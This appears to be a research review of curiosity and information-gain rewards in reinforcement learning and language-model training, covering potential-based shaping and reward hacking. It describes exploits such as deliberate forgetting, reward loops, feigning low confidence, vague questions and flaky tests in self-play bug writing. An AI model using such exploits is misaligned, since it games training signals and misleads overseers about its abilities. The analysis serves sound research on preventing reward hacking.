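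The coin of unknown bias shows when an agent gains by forgetting and relearning. The first two flips give 0.28 and 0.20 bits of expected information gain. Suppose the agent can erase its record of the flips in one step, and the bonus doesn't subtract the lost information. Its best schedule is to flip twice and then erase, which earns 0.16 bits per step. Over 300 steps that is about 48 bits, compared with about 3.5 for 300 flips without erasing. But if the agent had a new coin of unknown bias for each flip, it could earn 0.28 bits per step and would have no reason to erase anything. Deliberate forgetting should therefore appear late, when the agent has little left to learn or learns it very slowly.

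There seems to be no published case of an agent that damages its own knowledge to be rewarded for repairing it, so the case for deliberate forgetting rests so far on an argument about incentives. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, the forgetting came from the network or from decay the team imposed. The shifted cube in *CURIOUS* comes closest to a spoiled sensor, and the arm did practice more in response, but the experimenters made the shift and the arm had no action that could cause one.

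A researcher could easily test for deliberate forgetting by adding an action that only resets the world model. If agents with a positive-progress bonus used this action more as the environment ran out of new things to learn, and agents rewarded for signed progress over a fixed test set did not, that would be good evidence that the forgetting was deliberate. An agent with no bonus would show how often the reset happens by chance.

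*Low impact agency* (2023) describes a related incentive in agents that are penalized for their side effects. If an agent's own world model estimates the penalty, the agent has a reason to change the model so that its effects appear small. The distorted model could help the agent pursue its other goals by letting it act more freely. By contrast, a curious agent that also has a task and uses its model to plan will make worse plans if the model gets worse. An agent trained on curiosity alone loses only the bonuses that a good model would have helped it reach.

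## Bonuses that cannot be earned by going round in circles

An agent can earn a bonus by shaking a cup and looking inside, or by forgetting a room and relearning it, only if the designer rewards each gain in knowledge without subtracting the loss that made it possible. Hand-written rewards can contain the same mistake. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding robot from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal. It could collect unlimited reward by riding in small circles, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that led towards the goal and not penalised for the part that led away.

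### The cancelling sum

Ng, Harada and Russell published a general remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state of the environment a score φ, called its potential, and pays

bonus = γ · φ(next state) − φ(current state)

Let φₜ be the potential after t steps. The discounted bonuses over n steps are

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γφₙ − φₙ₋₁) = γⁿφₙ − φ₀

Each middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two end terms remain. If the potentials are bounded, γⁿφₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, and the total over an unlimited horizon is −φ₀, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy therefore receives the same total bonus, and any policy that was best for the task reward alone is still best.

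If the agent goes round a loop of k steps and returns to a state with potential φ₀, its discounted bonuses add up to −(1 − γᵏ)φ₀. This is what it would have earned by standing still for k steps, and it is zero without discounting. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and two places have potentials 2 and 5. Going from the first to the second gives 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and coming back gives 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2, or −2.88 after discounting, for a total of −0.38. Staying in the first place for two steps gives −0.2 each time, which also comes to −0.2 − 0.18 = −0.38 after discounting.

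This becomes an information reward if φ is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so that certainty has the highest potential. The bonus is the entropy before a step minus γ times the entropy after it. For the coin in the cup, with γ = 0.99, shaking gives a bonus of −0.99 and looking gives a bonus of 1. The second bonus is discounted to 0.99 at the start of the round, so the total is zero.

The drawback of this protection is that an agent trained on the bonus alone would have no reason to prefer learning to doing nothing. An agent that resolves a 1-bit uncertainty immediately earns 1 bit and then nothing, while an agent that never looks earns 0.01 bits at every step, which also adds up to 1 bit over an unlimited horizon after discounting. A potential-based bonus can only speed up learning on a task that has its own reward. It does this because an agent that has not yet learned the long-term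 consequences of its actions responds to the immediate bonus.

Finite episodes cause a further problem because the term γⁿφₙ no longer shrinks to zero, so the agent can raise it by choosing where the episode ends. To fix this, Grześ (2017) proposed setting the potential to zero at the last step.

### Potentials that depend on experience

The 1999 result covers scores that depend only on the current state of the environment, but a curiosity bonus also depends on what the agent has already seen. Lidayan and colleagues handle this by treating learning as one long decision problem, in which the state includes every observation, action and reward so far. The score, or potential, can then be any function of this history, such as the number of different places the agent has visited.

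The first theorem concerns meta-learning, in which an outer system searches for a learning algorithm that does well on a family of tasks. Only the outer system receives the bonus. If the bonus is potential-based, with a potential that depends on the history, the best algorithm for the combined reward is also the best for the task reward. The proof uses the same cancelling sum as before.

The converse of the theorem also holds. Suppose a bonus gives Δ more for some transition than any potential-based bonus would. Then there is an environment where a different action brings Δ/2 more task reward, so the bonus outweighs the difference and the agent chooses wrongly. A bonus that is not potential-based is therefore unsafe in at least one environment, though it may be harmless in the one the designer cares about.

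In ordinary reinforcement learning there is no outer system. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return per episode, while the potential keeps changing as the agent gains experience. For an episode of N steps,

combined return = task return − φ(start of episode) + γᴺ · φ(end of episode)

Every policy starts the episode with the same potential, but the final potential depends on the policy, so a policy can gain by ending the episode with a higher one. The second theorem limits this gain. If the potential never decreases and has an upper limit, it must level off, so for any small amount ε there is a point in training after which it rises by less than ε. From then on, a policy that maximises the combined return gives up less than ε of task return.

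The theorem gives no estimate of when that point arrives. Its proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length, so if one ends early, the system has to give the bonus for the missing steps at once.

Many natural choices of potential don't meet both conditions, that it never decreases and that it has an upper limit. Prediction error decreases when the agent looks away from a noisy TV. The number of different pictures seen on a screen of white noise never decreases, but it has no upper limit. Lidayan and colleagues list information gain among the bonuses that fit naturally, but its potential, minus entropy, decreases whenever an observation makes the agent less certain, for example when it glimpses movement in a room it thought was empty. Minus entropy also has no upper limit when the unknown is continuous, such as the bias of a coin.

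### Paying for the best accuracy so far

Lidayan and colleagues show how a designer could meet both conditions with a bonus for improving the world model. The system keeps a fixed set of recorded transitions and measures accuracy as the fall in the model's average error on them since the start of training. The potential is the highest accuracy so far, smoothed so that one lucky measurement counts for less:

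new potential = ½ × old potential + ½ × (the larger of the old potential and the current accuracy)

This potential can't decrease, and it can't exceed the initial error, because no model has an error below zero.

In the example of the forgotten room, if we ignore smoothing and discounting, the potential based on the best score so far rises to 0.8 when the network first learns the room and stays there. Later rounds of forgetting and relearning therefore earn nothing. But unlike a signed bonus, this potential subtracts nothing when the network forgets, so it gives the agent no reason to remember.

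A noisy TV doesn't provide a lasting bonus for a similar reason. Watching more frames may help the model learn the average picture, which improves its accuracy once. After that, its predictions for the recorded frames can't improve much, so the bonus stops. Shuffling a deck earns nothing if the test set covers how shuffling works but not the current order of the cards. Useless detail earns a bonus only if it improves predictions on the test set, so designers can influence what the agent learns by choosing which transitions to include in that set. In an unexplored environment, though, they may not know which to choose.

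Lidayan and colleagues suggest regularly refreshing the test set, for example with the transitions the model has recently predicted worst, so that the agent doesn't run out of things to learn. This could reopen both routes. In a world with a television, the worst-predicted transitions would be television frames, and a network might memorise each new batch. If the record of best accuracy also restarts with each new set, an agent that has forgotten something just before the refresh can earn a bonus for relearning it. The second theorem holds only if each set stays in place long enough for the potential to level off.

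One test of the idea used a world of eight places in a row, with task reward only at the far end. Near the start, a "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between two places. When the weight on a prediction-error bonus was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and got almost no task reward. With the converted bonus, the agent learned to reach the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus, without getting stuck.

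This is a weak test of the method's usefulness, because Lidayan and colleagues included a second part in the converted bonus, a potential for unfamiliar places that they set by hand. It was 0 at the start, 1 at the next three places and 3 at the rest, so it pointed the agent towards the goal. The accuracy part also helped on its own, but the world model was a table of counts that learned any predictable transition from one example. Nobody seems to have tried the best-accuracy bonus with a neural network that can forget.

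### Bandits, levers and a car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues ran three other experiments, each comparing a potential-based bonus with a simpler one.

The first experiment tested meta-learning on a choice between two slot-machine arms, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The agent had ten pulls and did not know which arm was better. Without a bonus, the outer system began with agents that explored too much and slowly learned to produce better ones. Lidayan and colleagues used the number of pulls of the first arm that had paid out as the potential, which encourages the agent to stay with that arm. The outer system then found good agents sooner and still reached the best strategy. When it received the same number directly as a bonus, it settled on agents that never left the first arm that paid out. If the first pull pays out, there is a one in ten chance that it came from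 the worse arm, and these agents would keep pulling that arm regardless of later results.

In the second experiment, one of 100 levers gave a reward of 10. An agent with a bonus for varied behavior, equal to ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls, kept switching between the correct lever and others. Always pulling the correct lever gives 10 per step, but rotating through ten levers, including the correct one, gives an average of 1 plus a bonus of at least 23. An agent whose potential was the number of different levers tried explored more than an agent without a bonus and still learned to pull the correct lever every time.

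The second bonus can help an agent explore without changing the best policy. With γ = 0.9, trying a new lever earns the agent 0.9 more than repeating an old one. But the higher potential then lowers the bonus by 0.1 at every later step, and these losses add up to exactly 0.9 after discounting. The bonus therefore gives an agent with perfect foresight no reason to prefer a new lever, but it can encourage a learning agent to try one because the agent notices the immediate 0.9 before the later losses.

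The third experiment used the MountainCar valley, which the car can leave only by rocking back and forth. Each step cost 1, so the best policy was to leave quickly. Lidayan and colleagues compared three uses of the car's distance from the lowest point:

- **As a direct bonus:** the car climbed higher early in training, but learned to avoid the goal and stay in the valley, where it could keep collecting the bonus.
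- **As a potential:** the car did not learn to avoid the goal, but it learned no faster than with no bonus, possibly because rolling back cost it what it had just earned.
- **With the greatest distance so far as the potential:** the car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus.

The third version works like a bonus based on the best accuracy so far, since the car loses nothing by rolling back but earns nothing for climbing to the same height again. The test problems are small, and the designers used what they knew about the task to choose the potentials. The experiments support the theorems but give little evidence of how well such bonuses work for curiosity in large environments.

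### Converting an existing bonus

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert the bonus without requiring a designer to find a good potential. The agent receives its usual bonus at every step except the last, where the system deducts all the earlier bonuses, adjusted for discounting. If the bonuses in a four-step episode are 1, 1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the deduction at the fourth step is 1/0.9³ + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9, or about 3.72. Discounted to the start of the episode, the deduction is 2.71, the same as the three bonuses. The discounted total is therefore zero for every policy, so no policy can gain from the bonus over a full episode.

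The conversion works for any bonus that does not depend on the agent's future actions, including prediction error and RND. Forbes and colleagues see the delay as an advantage because the agent follows the bonus for a while before it can learn that the bonus is worthless.

The delay can also mislead the agent. If an agent earns a bonus of 0.01 per step in a 640-step episode and γ = 0.99, its bonuses add up to 6.39, but the final deduction is about 614. The agent can therefore learn that places it reaches late in an episode are bad and places near the start are good, which is usually the opposite of what an explorer needs. Forbes and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the typical bonus and the typical deduction are both about zero.

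Their longer paper adds a version that subtracts each bonus a fixed number of steps after giving it. They tested all of these in DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n counts visits to the same square within the episode. If α is large, the agent can gain by delaying reaching the goal. With γ = 0.995, a one-step delay reduces the value of a goal reward of 1 by at most 0.005, so with α = 0.025 an agent can gain by waiting on a square it has visited up to three times.

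Each cell gives the number of training steps, in millions, before the agent reached the goal reliably, followed by its average episode length afterwards:

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95; 35.9 | Never | Never |
| Visit count | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end | 2.29; 37.1 | Never | Never |
| Deducted at the end, average removed | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |
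| Deducted after 10 steps | 1.01; 37.4 | 1.17; 37.6 | 1.18; 37.6 |

The plain conversion failed in two of the three settings, so that version needed the average removed. Even then, the agent took about 51 steps where 37 were enough. In the first setting, where the ordinary bonus did little harm, the conversion slowed learning slightly, perhaps because the agent learned to ignore the bonus before it had solved the task. Deducting each bonus after ten steps worked well in all three settings. However, Forbes and colleagues report the spread among 16 parallel copies of the environment, which does not show how much the results would vary between separate training runs.

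In a grid where the agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff, agents with an RND bonus or the plain conversion never reached the goal. With the average removed, the agent did as well as one with no bonus. It did better than that agent in a longer version of the grid, but none of the agents there learned to avoid the cliff consistently.

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the bonus at the end of each episode, because what an agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next. When the bonus is meant to represent knowledge, that is a good reason to prefer a potential that carries over between episodes. The conversion is more practical when a designer already has a working bonus and only wants to keep it from changing the final policy.

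Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2025) measured how count-based, maximum-entropy and curiosity bonuses change the behavior of PPO agents in MiniGrid tasks, including DoorKey. Metoyer (2026) reports in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that a correction of this kind reduced some of the reward hacking, but not all of it.

One reason may be that practical systems don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions. The classical guarantee covers a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats the guarantee as conditional when systems reuse stored experience, learn from their own value estimates or rescale rewards. For example, if a system stores bonuses calculated with an older potential, the middle terms of the sum no longer cancel.

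### A capped reward that agents still got stuck on

The theorems describe policies that maximise the combined return. Metoyer tested whether a standard learning algorithm finds such a policy when the bonus has a strict upper limit, and found that it often does not.

The agents had three simulated needs: to explore, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started every episode at 0.5 and grew slowly, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowered the first need a little, and picking up the key or opening the door reset the matching need to zero. The agent's total drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it began at 0.75. The bonus was

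bonus = drive before the step − drive after the step

This has the same form as the signed change in entropy, with drive in place of uncertainty. The terms cancel in the same way, so no policy can earn more than 0.75 per episode from it.

Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action, a free button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earned the full 0.75 immediately. PPO agents trained with the button solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

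Even with the button available, solving the task earns more reward than leaving it unsolved. An episode without a solution can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer calculated the return from solving the task with one or two button presses on 200 layouts of each environment, and it was always at least 1.46. The best policy presses the button and then solves the task. Metoyer did this calculation after the experiments and assumed that the agent could see the whole layout, whereas the real agents saw only a small area in front of them.

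The agents also did not learn to press the button constantly. In DoorKey their actions stayed close to random, with an entropy of 2.66 to 2.79 bits, compared with 2.81 for a random choice among the seven actions. They pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a random agent. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door. When Metoyer replayed them, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum bonus. The incentive was sound, but the learning algorithm failed to find the policy that earned the most reward.

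The button may have done damage by making the bonus useless as a guide. Without the button, picking up the key earns a bonus of at least 0.25, because the need has grown to at least 0.5. A random agent presses the button about once every seven steps. At the slower growth rate, the need grows back to only about 0.04 in that time, so picking up the key earns a bonus of about 0.002.

This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent with no bonus solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while the agent with the button solved it in 1 of 20 in the comparable setting. Metoyer suggests that the frequent rewards for pressing the button drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training method rescales its estimates of how good each action was within every batch, which could make this worse. Metoyer did not test this explanation. Turning the rescaling off did not help, but agents with no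 bonus also failed in that setting, so the result doesn't show whether rescaling contributed to the problem.

Charging the agent for each press solved the problem:

| Price per press | Runs that solved DoorKey, of 20 | Median presses per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38.6 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The change fits a calculation on a smaller grid, where the best policy stops pressing the button when the penalty for pressing is above about 0.011. With a penalty of 0.1, learning was still slower than without a button. Before the experiment, Metoyer predicted that this penalty would not be enough and that about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, and the paper reports each of them.

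Some agents learned loops even without the button. When the needs grew fast, agents in DoorKey learned to repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again. This happened in nine of ten runs at the fastest rate. Each pick-up brought an immediate reward, but the other two needs rose almost to their maximum, so these agents had an average return of about −0.94. Solving the task would have earned at least 0.97 on every layout. Agents in KeyCorridor also repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all of them stopped. The cancelling sum guarantees that such a loop brings no net gain, but an agent that responds to immediate rewards can still learn it.

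### How far this applies to information rewards

Metoyer tested one learning algorithm on two small tasks, and none of the agents had an information reward. The paper lists novelty bonuses with a memory that the agent can reset as an untested case.

Such a case would differ from the button because the best accuracy so far does not reset between episodes. Metoyer's needs return at the start of every episode, so the agent can collect 0.75 again each time, however long it trains. Episodic novelty bonuses also renew each episode. But once the agent has earned the bonus for a given improvement in accuracy, it can't earn it again in any later episode, so the distraction should fade as training goes on. This could still take many steps, and an agent might learn little about the task in the meantime.

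The bonus in these experiments was also unusually easy to collect, because one press earned all of it. An agent can't learn the laws of its environment from a single action. The nearest equivalent for a signed entropy bonus would be an action that makes the agent's beliefs more certain without making them more accurate. The agent would collect the full bonus in one step, and the bonus would give it no further reason to look at anything.

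The penalty may be harder to apply in other settings than the failure is to reproduce there. Metoyer knew which action to penalize because it was pressing a single button that had no other use. An agent that stays away from a room until its network forgets it, or shakes a cup before looking inside, uses the same movements that it needs for its task, so a designer would have to penalize the pattern of behavior instead of a single action.

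## Information rewards in the training of language models

A language model agent acts by writing text, such as a question to a user or a query to a search engine, and the reply becomes part of the text it reads before writing again. Some researchers reward the model for questions and searches that change its beliefs. Others train one model to write practice questions and reward it when a second model, the solver, is unsure of the answers.

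The methods below for rewarding questions and searches all use GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such ties in 31% to 42% of groups early in training on two sets of tasks, and in 76% to 81% on a third set of long customer-service tasks. An information reward gives the model something to learn from in those groups.

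### Rewarding replies that change the next message

InfoPO measures how much a reply affects what the model writes next. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's actual next message twice, once with the real reply in view and once with the reply replaced by the text "No information found."

reward for a question = average over tokens of [ log p(token | history, reply) − log p(token | history, placeholder) ]

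Suppose a user wants a flight, the model asks where they are leaving from, and the user answers "Boston". The model then writes a ten-token search that includes the city. If it gives the token "Boston" a probability of 0.9 after the real reply and 0.05 when a placeholder replaces it, the difference in natural logarithms is 2.9. If the other nine tokens are equally likely either way, the reward, averaged over the ten tokens, is 0.29. The system only rescores text that the model has already written, so it needs no extra conversations, but training takes about 1.6 times as long.

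Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next message. However, their proof leaves out the division by message length and compares the model's behavior with its average behavior over all the replies the user might have given, while the real system compares it with the model's behavior after a placeholder reply. Without the division, using a placeholder adds the divergence between the average behavior and the placeholder behavior to the expected reward, and this divergence is never negative. A user who always types "Fine, go ahead" conveys no information, but the question still earns a reward if the model would have acted differently after "No information found." Kong and colleagues tried four placeholders, including random tokens, and the mean differed by less than 7% from the default. The placeholder's wording therefore matters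 little, but none of the four represents an average reply.

They also prove that a model needs a minimum amount of information to succeed. If a user has one of eight equally likely goals and the model must identify it 90% of the time, the information must total at least 2.25 bits. But a model can collect far more than that and still fail, because the reward depends on whether the user's reply affects the model's next message, not on whether it helps with the task. In a conversational version of the noisy TV, the model asks for a random serial number and repeats it back, so the reply has a large effect on the next message.

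InfoPO therefore combines the information reward with the task outcome:

training signal = outcome score + β × gate × information score

Both scores are relative to the group. The gate is 1/(1 + e^(σ/T)), where σ is the spread of outcomes in the group and T is a constant. It equals 0.5 when all attempts have the same outcome and shrinks as the outcomes differ more, faster when T is smaller. For the customer-service tasks, T is 0.05, so a single success in five attempts lowers the gate to less than 0.001. For UserGym, a set of eight kinds of conversation, T is 0.5, so the gate never falls much below 0.25 on tasks scored 0 or 1.

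Kong and colleagues trained two small models with a simulated user. The table shows the average of 13 task scores:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best method without an information reward | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |

The information reward helped when the gate limited it, but without the gate the 7B model did slightly worse than the best competing method. With no task reward, the 4B model did no better than before training.

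### Broad questions and long answers

A model might exploit this reward by asking broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?", which draw long replies and so cause large changes in its next message. Kong and colleagues tested for this by sorting the trained model's questions into two types. Targeted questions asked for at least one item on a predefined list, such as a customer ID or an order number. Generic questions named no such item. They then compared the rewards for the two types, with and without the gate:

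| Measure | InfoPO | InfoPO without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Mean reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Mean reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation of reward with response length | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar response lengths | 0.319 | −0.055 |
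| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, the largest rewards went mostly to targeted questions, and length explained little of the difference. This is good evidence that InfoPO's success does not come mainly from vague questions. Without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones on average, and conversations grew longer. The result without the gate comes closer than any other language model result covered here to showing a model gaming an information reward.

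The test has several limits. Kong and colleagues do not report how often the model asked each type of question, so part of the gap between 58.8% and 12.4% may exist only because targeted questions were more common. More than a quarter of the highest-reward turns belonged to neither type. A question counts as targeted even if it asks for a listed item that the model doesn't need, so the test can't detect a model that asks for an order number just to get a reply. The test also doesn't include a model trained on the task reward alone, so we can't tell whether InfoPO makes generic questions more common.

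A second test partly addresses this. In the customer-service tasks, Kong and colleagues labelled each action as good, meaningless (such as a repeated question or an invalid command) or an informative failure (such as looking up an order that doesn't exist). Good actions earned an average reward of 0.380 and meaningless ones 0.017. Repeated questions should earn little in any case, because the first answer is still in the conversation, so hiding the second changes almost nothing.

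### Rewarding belief in the right answer

InfoPO computes its information reward without access to the correct answer. Two other methods check against a known answer, which makes them harder to exploit but limits them to tasks that have one.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models to play 20 Questions, in which the player has to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the system measures b, the probability that the model gives to the true word when prompted about it. The reward for each question is

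reward = outcome + λ × max(log b after − log b before, 0) − penalties

If the probability of the true word rises from 0.01 to 0.10, its natural logarithm rises by 2.3, which adds 0.23 to the reward when λ = 0.1. A win adds 2, each question subtracts 0.05, and a repeated question subtracts 1.

The 4B model won 13% of games before this stage of training, 24% after standard GRPO and 34% with the belief reward. The 1.7B model won 10%, 17% and 25% in the same three conditions. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with about 670 billion parameters, won 14% without special training for the game. The benefit carried over to a simulated customer-service task, where the 4B model beat standard GRPO by 11 percentage points. Training collapsed when the weight on the belief reward, λ, was 0.5 or more, as might be expected given that the raw change in belief ranged from about −22 to 24 and could easily outweigh a win.

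Because of the maximum in the formula, the model gains reward when its belief in the true word rises but loses none when it falls. As with the coin in the cup, a signed reward would cancel over a loop. If the belief goes from 0.01 to 0.10, back to 0.01 and up to 0.10 again, the clipped reward is 0.46 and the signed reward is 0.23. The second rise takes two extra questions, which carry a total penalty of 0.10, so the loop yields a small net gain if it doesn't reduce the chance of winning.

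Auzina and colleagues found that the unclipped version did noticeably worse. They explain that large negative changes overwhelmed the outcome reward and made training unstable. In this case, a designer would have to give up performance to get the theoretical protection against loops.

The way they assign credit provides some protection instead. Each question is scored on its own change in the model's belief plus the final outcome, relative to the same turn in the other attempts. A question that lowers the belief gets no credit for the recovery that follows, so training does not directly encourage the model to lower its belief first.

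Clipping also rewards random fluctuations, since it keeps the rises and sets the falls to zero. If the logarithm of b varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.2 per turn, the average clipped change would be 0.08, which would add 0.008 to the reward after weighting. The penalty for asking a question is 0.05, so this small version of the noisy TV problem would not give the agent a reason to ask more questions.

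*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewards searches instead of questions. The system samples several answers from the model with and without the retrieved documents. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one, and estimates the probability of each group.

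The obvious reward would be the fall in entropy over the groups, but Hu and colleagues point out that this can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose a model starts with four equally likely answers, and a misleading document makes it certain of a wrong one. Its entropy falls from 2 bits to 0, so it would earn 2 bits for being misled. They therefore use

reward for a search = log p(correct answer | documents) − log p(correct answer | no documents)

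If the probability of the correct answer rises from 25% to 75%, the reward is 1.58 bits. If a misleading document lowers that probability from 25% to 5%, the reward is −2.32 bits.

The formula always compares the documents a search returns with having no documents, even when the model has already found some. A second search that returns the same useful page therefore earns the full reward again. Hu and colleagues average the rewards over an attempt instead of adding them, so repeating a good search can raise the overall reward only by diluting the effect of a bad one.

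A 3B model trained this way averaged 34.6% accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 29.9% when the weight on the information reward was zero. Part of this gain may be chance. Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 gave averages of 32.7%, 31.5%, 34.6%, 30.4% and 32.0%. Neighbouring weights differ by roughly one to four points, and the headline result uses the best of the five. Every nonzero weight beat zero, so the reward probably helps, but by less than the best result suggests.

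### Pretending not to know

All these rewards depend on a difference between before and after, so a model could in principle raise them by starting with falsely low confidence. In 20 Questions, a model that ends with a belief of 0.5 in the true word gains 3.9 if it started at 0.01 and 8.5 if it started at 0.0001. With λ = 0.1, the model that started lower earns 0.46 more reward for reaching the same final belief. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental finding.

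GRPO should remove most of this incentive. Every attempt in a group starts from the same prompt and so has the same starting belief, which cancels out when the system subtracts the group's average reward, apart from the effect of clipping. The system also reads the starting belief directly as a probability, not from anything the model writes, and training reinforces only the text of the questions.

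The risk would be greater in a system that asked the model to state its confidence as a number, because the model could write a low one. It would also be greater if the system measured confidence after the model had written some text and gave credit to the whole conversation, because the model could then talk itself into a wrong guess and earn a reward when the next reply corrected it. The method of Hu and colleagues gives credit to the whole attempt, but it measures the starting confidence from the question alone, so nothing the model writes can lower it.

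Training might still lower the starting confidence as a side effect, since the same network produces both the questions and the beliefs. Researchers could check by measuring the model's starting confidence on a fixed set of problems throughout training, along with its accuracy on them when it asks no questions. If confidence fell while this accuracy stayed the same, the measured gains would be partly false.

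### Rewarding questions that leave a solver unsure

In self-play, one model writes questions and another, often the same network with a different prompt, tries to answer them. The writer should produce questions that are neither trivial nor impossible, so designers reward it according to how the solver does over several attempts. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, compared four such rules:

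- **Absolute Zero** uses one minus the solver's success rate, so the writer earns more the more often the solver fails.
- **Threshold** gives 1 unless the solver always succeeds or always fails.
- **R-Zero** gives most when half of the solver's answers match its most common answer.
- **Variance**, their own rule, gives most when the solver is right half the time.

All four rules measure how the solver's answers come out, not why. Suppose the question is "I flipped a coin this morning. Which side came up?" The solver guesses, and if four of eight guesses match the answer key, the writer earns as much as it would for an excellent question that the solver has half learned. A question with two reasonable readings has the same effect. The other problem is an easy question with a wrong answer key, which the solver "fails" every time. The table shows the writer's reward for each case, followed by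 the solver's average benchmark score after training with that rule:

| Rule | Coin-flip question, 4 of 8 correct | Easy question with a wrong key, 0 of 8 correct | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.5 | 1 | 40.7 |
| Threshold | 1 | 0 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero | 1 | 0 | 43.6 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.04 | 44.9 |

The untrained model scored 35.8, so all four rules helped. Rules that aim for a 50% split did better than the rule that rewards failure, but the comparison used one 4B model, and the variance rule beat R-Zero's by only 1.3 points. The comparison also tested the rules inside SPICE, where the writer bases each question on a real document. It didn't measure how many questions were ambiguous or unanswerable under each rule.

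The original Absolute Zero has some protection not shown in the table. Its tasks are programs, and it gets the answers by running the code, so a wrong answer key is unlikely. A program that used random numbers could still produce an unpredictable answer unless the system rejected the program.

SPICE takes its answer keys from documents that the solver can't see. This prevents many wrong keys, but the question writer can still inflate its reward by asking questions that can't be answered without the document, such as how many people attended an unnamed meeting. SPICE instructs the writer to avoid such questions, but it counts any question in the correct format as valid. A solver guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, which gives the writer an expected reward of about 0.68 out of 1 over eight attempts, compared with 0.04 for an easy, fair question.

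The training results show that this did not take over, at least early on. Liu and colleagues froze the question writer at step 200 and tested later versions of the solver on its questions. The success rate rose from 55% to 85%, so most of those questions had answers the solver could work out. When they froze the solver instead, its success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the writer trained. They attribute the drop to harder questions, and one of their examples shows a lookup question turning into a problem with several steps. But more ambiguous questions would also lower the success rate, and they report no matching test of whether a better solver could answer the late questions.

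The clearest figure for declining quality concerns R-Zero, which uses no documents and trains its solver on answers that the system generates itself. Liu and colleagues cite a fall in the accuracy of these answers from 79% to 63%, and say that performance began to decline after three or four rounds. The reward rule probably contributes to this because it favours questions on which only about half of the solver's answers agree, where the most common answer is least reliable.

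Rewarding the writer for disagreement among several solvers, measured as for an ensemble, could separate these cases better than using one solver. The writer would earn nothing when all the solvers guess at the coin flip, but it would earn a reward when they are sure of different answers, because some of them then have something to learn. A wrong answer key would earn nothing when all the solvers agree. An ambiguous question could still earn a reward if each solver always read it one way but different solvers read it differently.

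### A test that fails at random

Rewards for the solver's difficulty have a particular weakness when the question writer also supplies the test. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model to plant bugs in real software and then repair them. In the first role, the model writes the bug, a script that runs the tests and a parser that reads the results. In the second, it tries to fix the bug. If s is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed, the bug writer's reward is

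- −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The ideal bug is one that the solver fixes rarely but not never. Suppose each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p. The expected reward for a valid bug is then

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)ᴳ

where the last term accounts for the risk that every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the maximum is about 0.37, at p ≈ 0.26. The result is the same whether the solver finds the bug hard or fixes it every time but has a correct repair rejected at random 74% of the time. So if a random test gets past the checks, no honest bug has a higher expected reward. The random test also keeps its value. An honest bug becomes easier as the solver improves, and the writer then has to find a harder one, but the solver can't learn to beat a random number generator.

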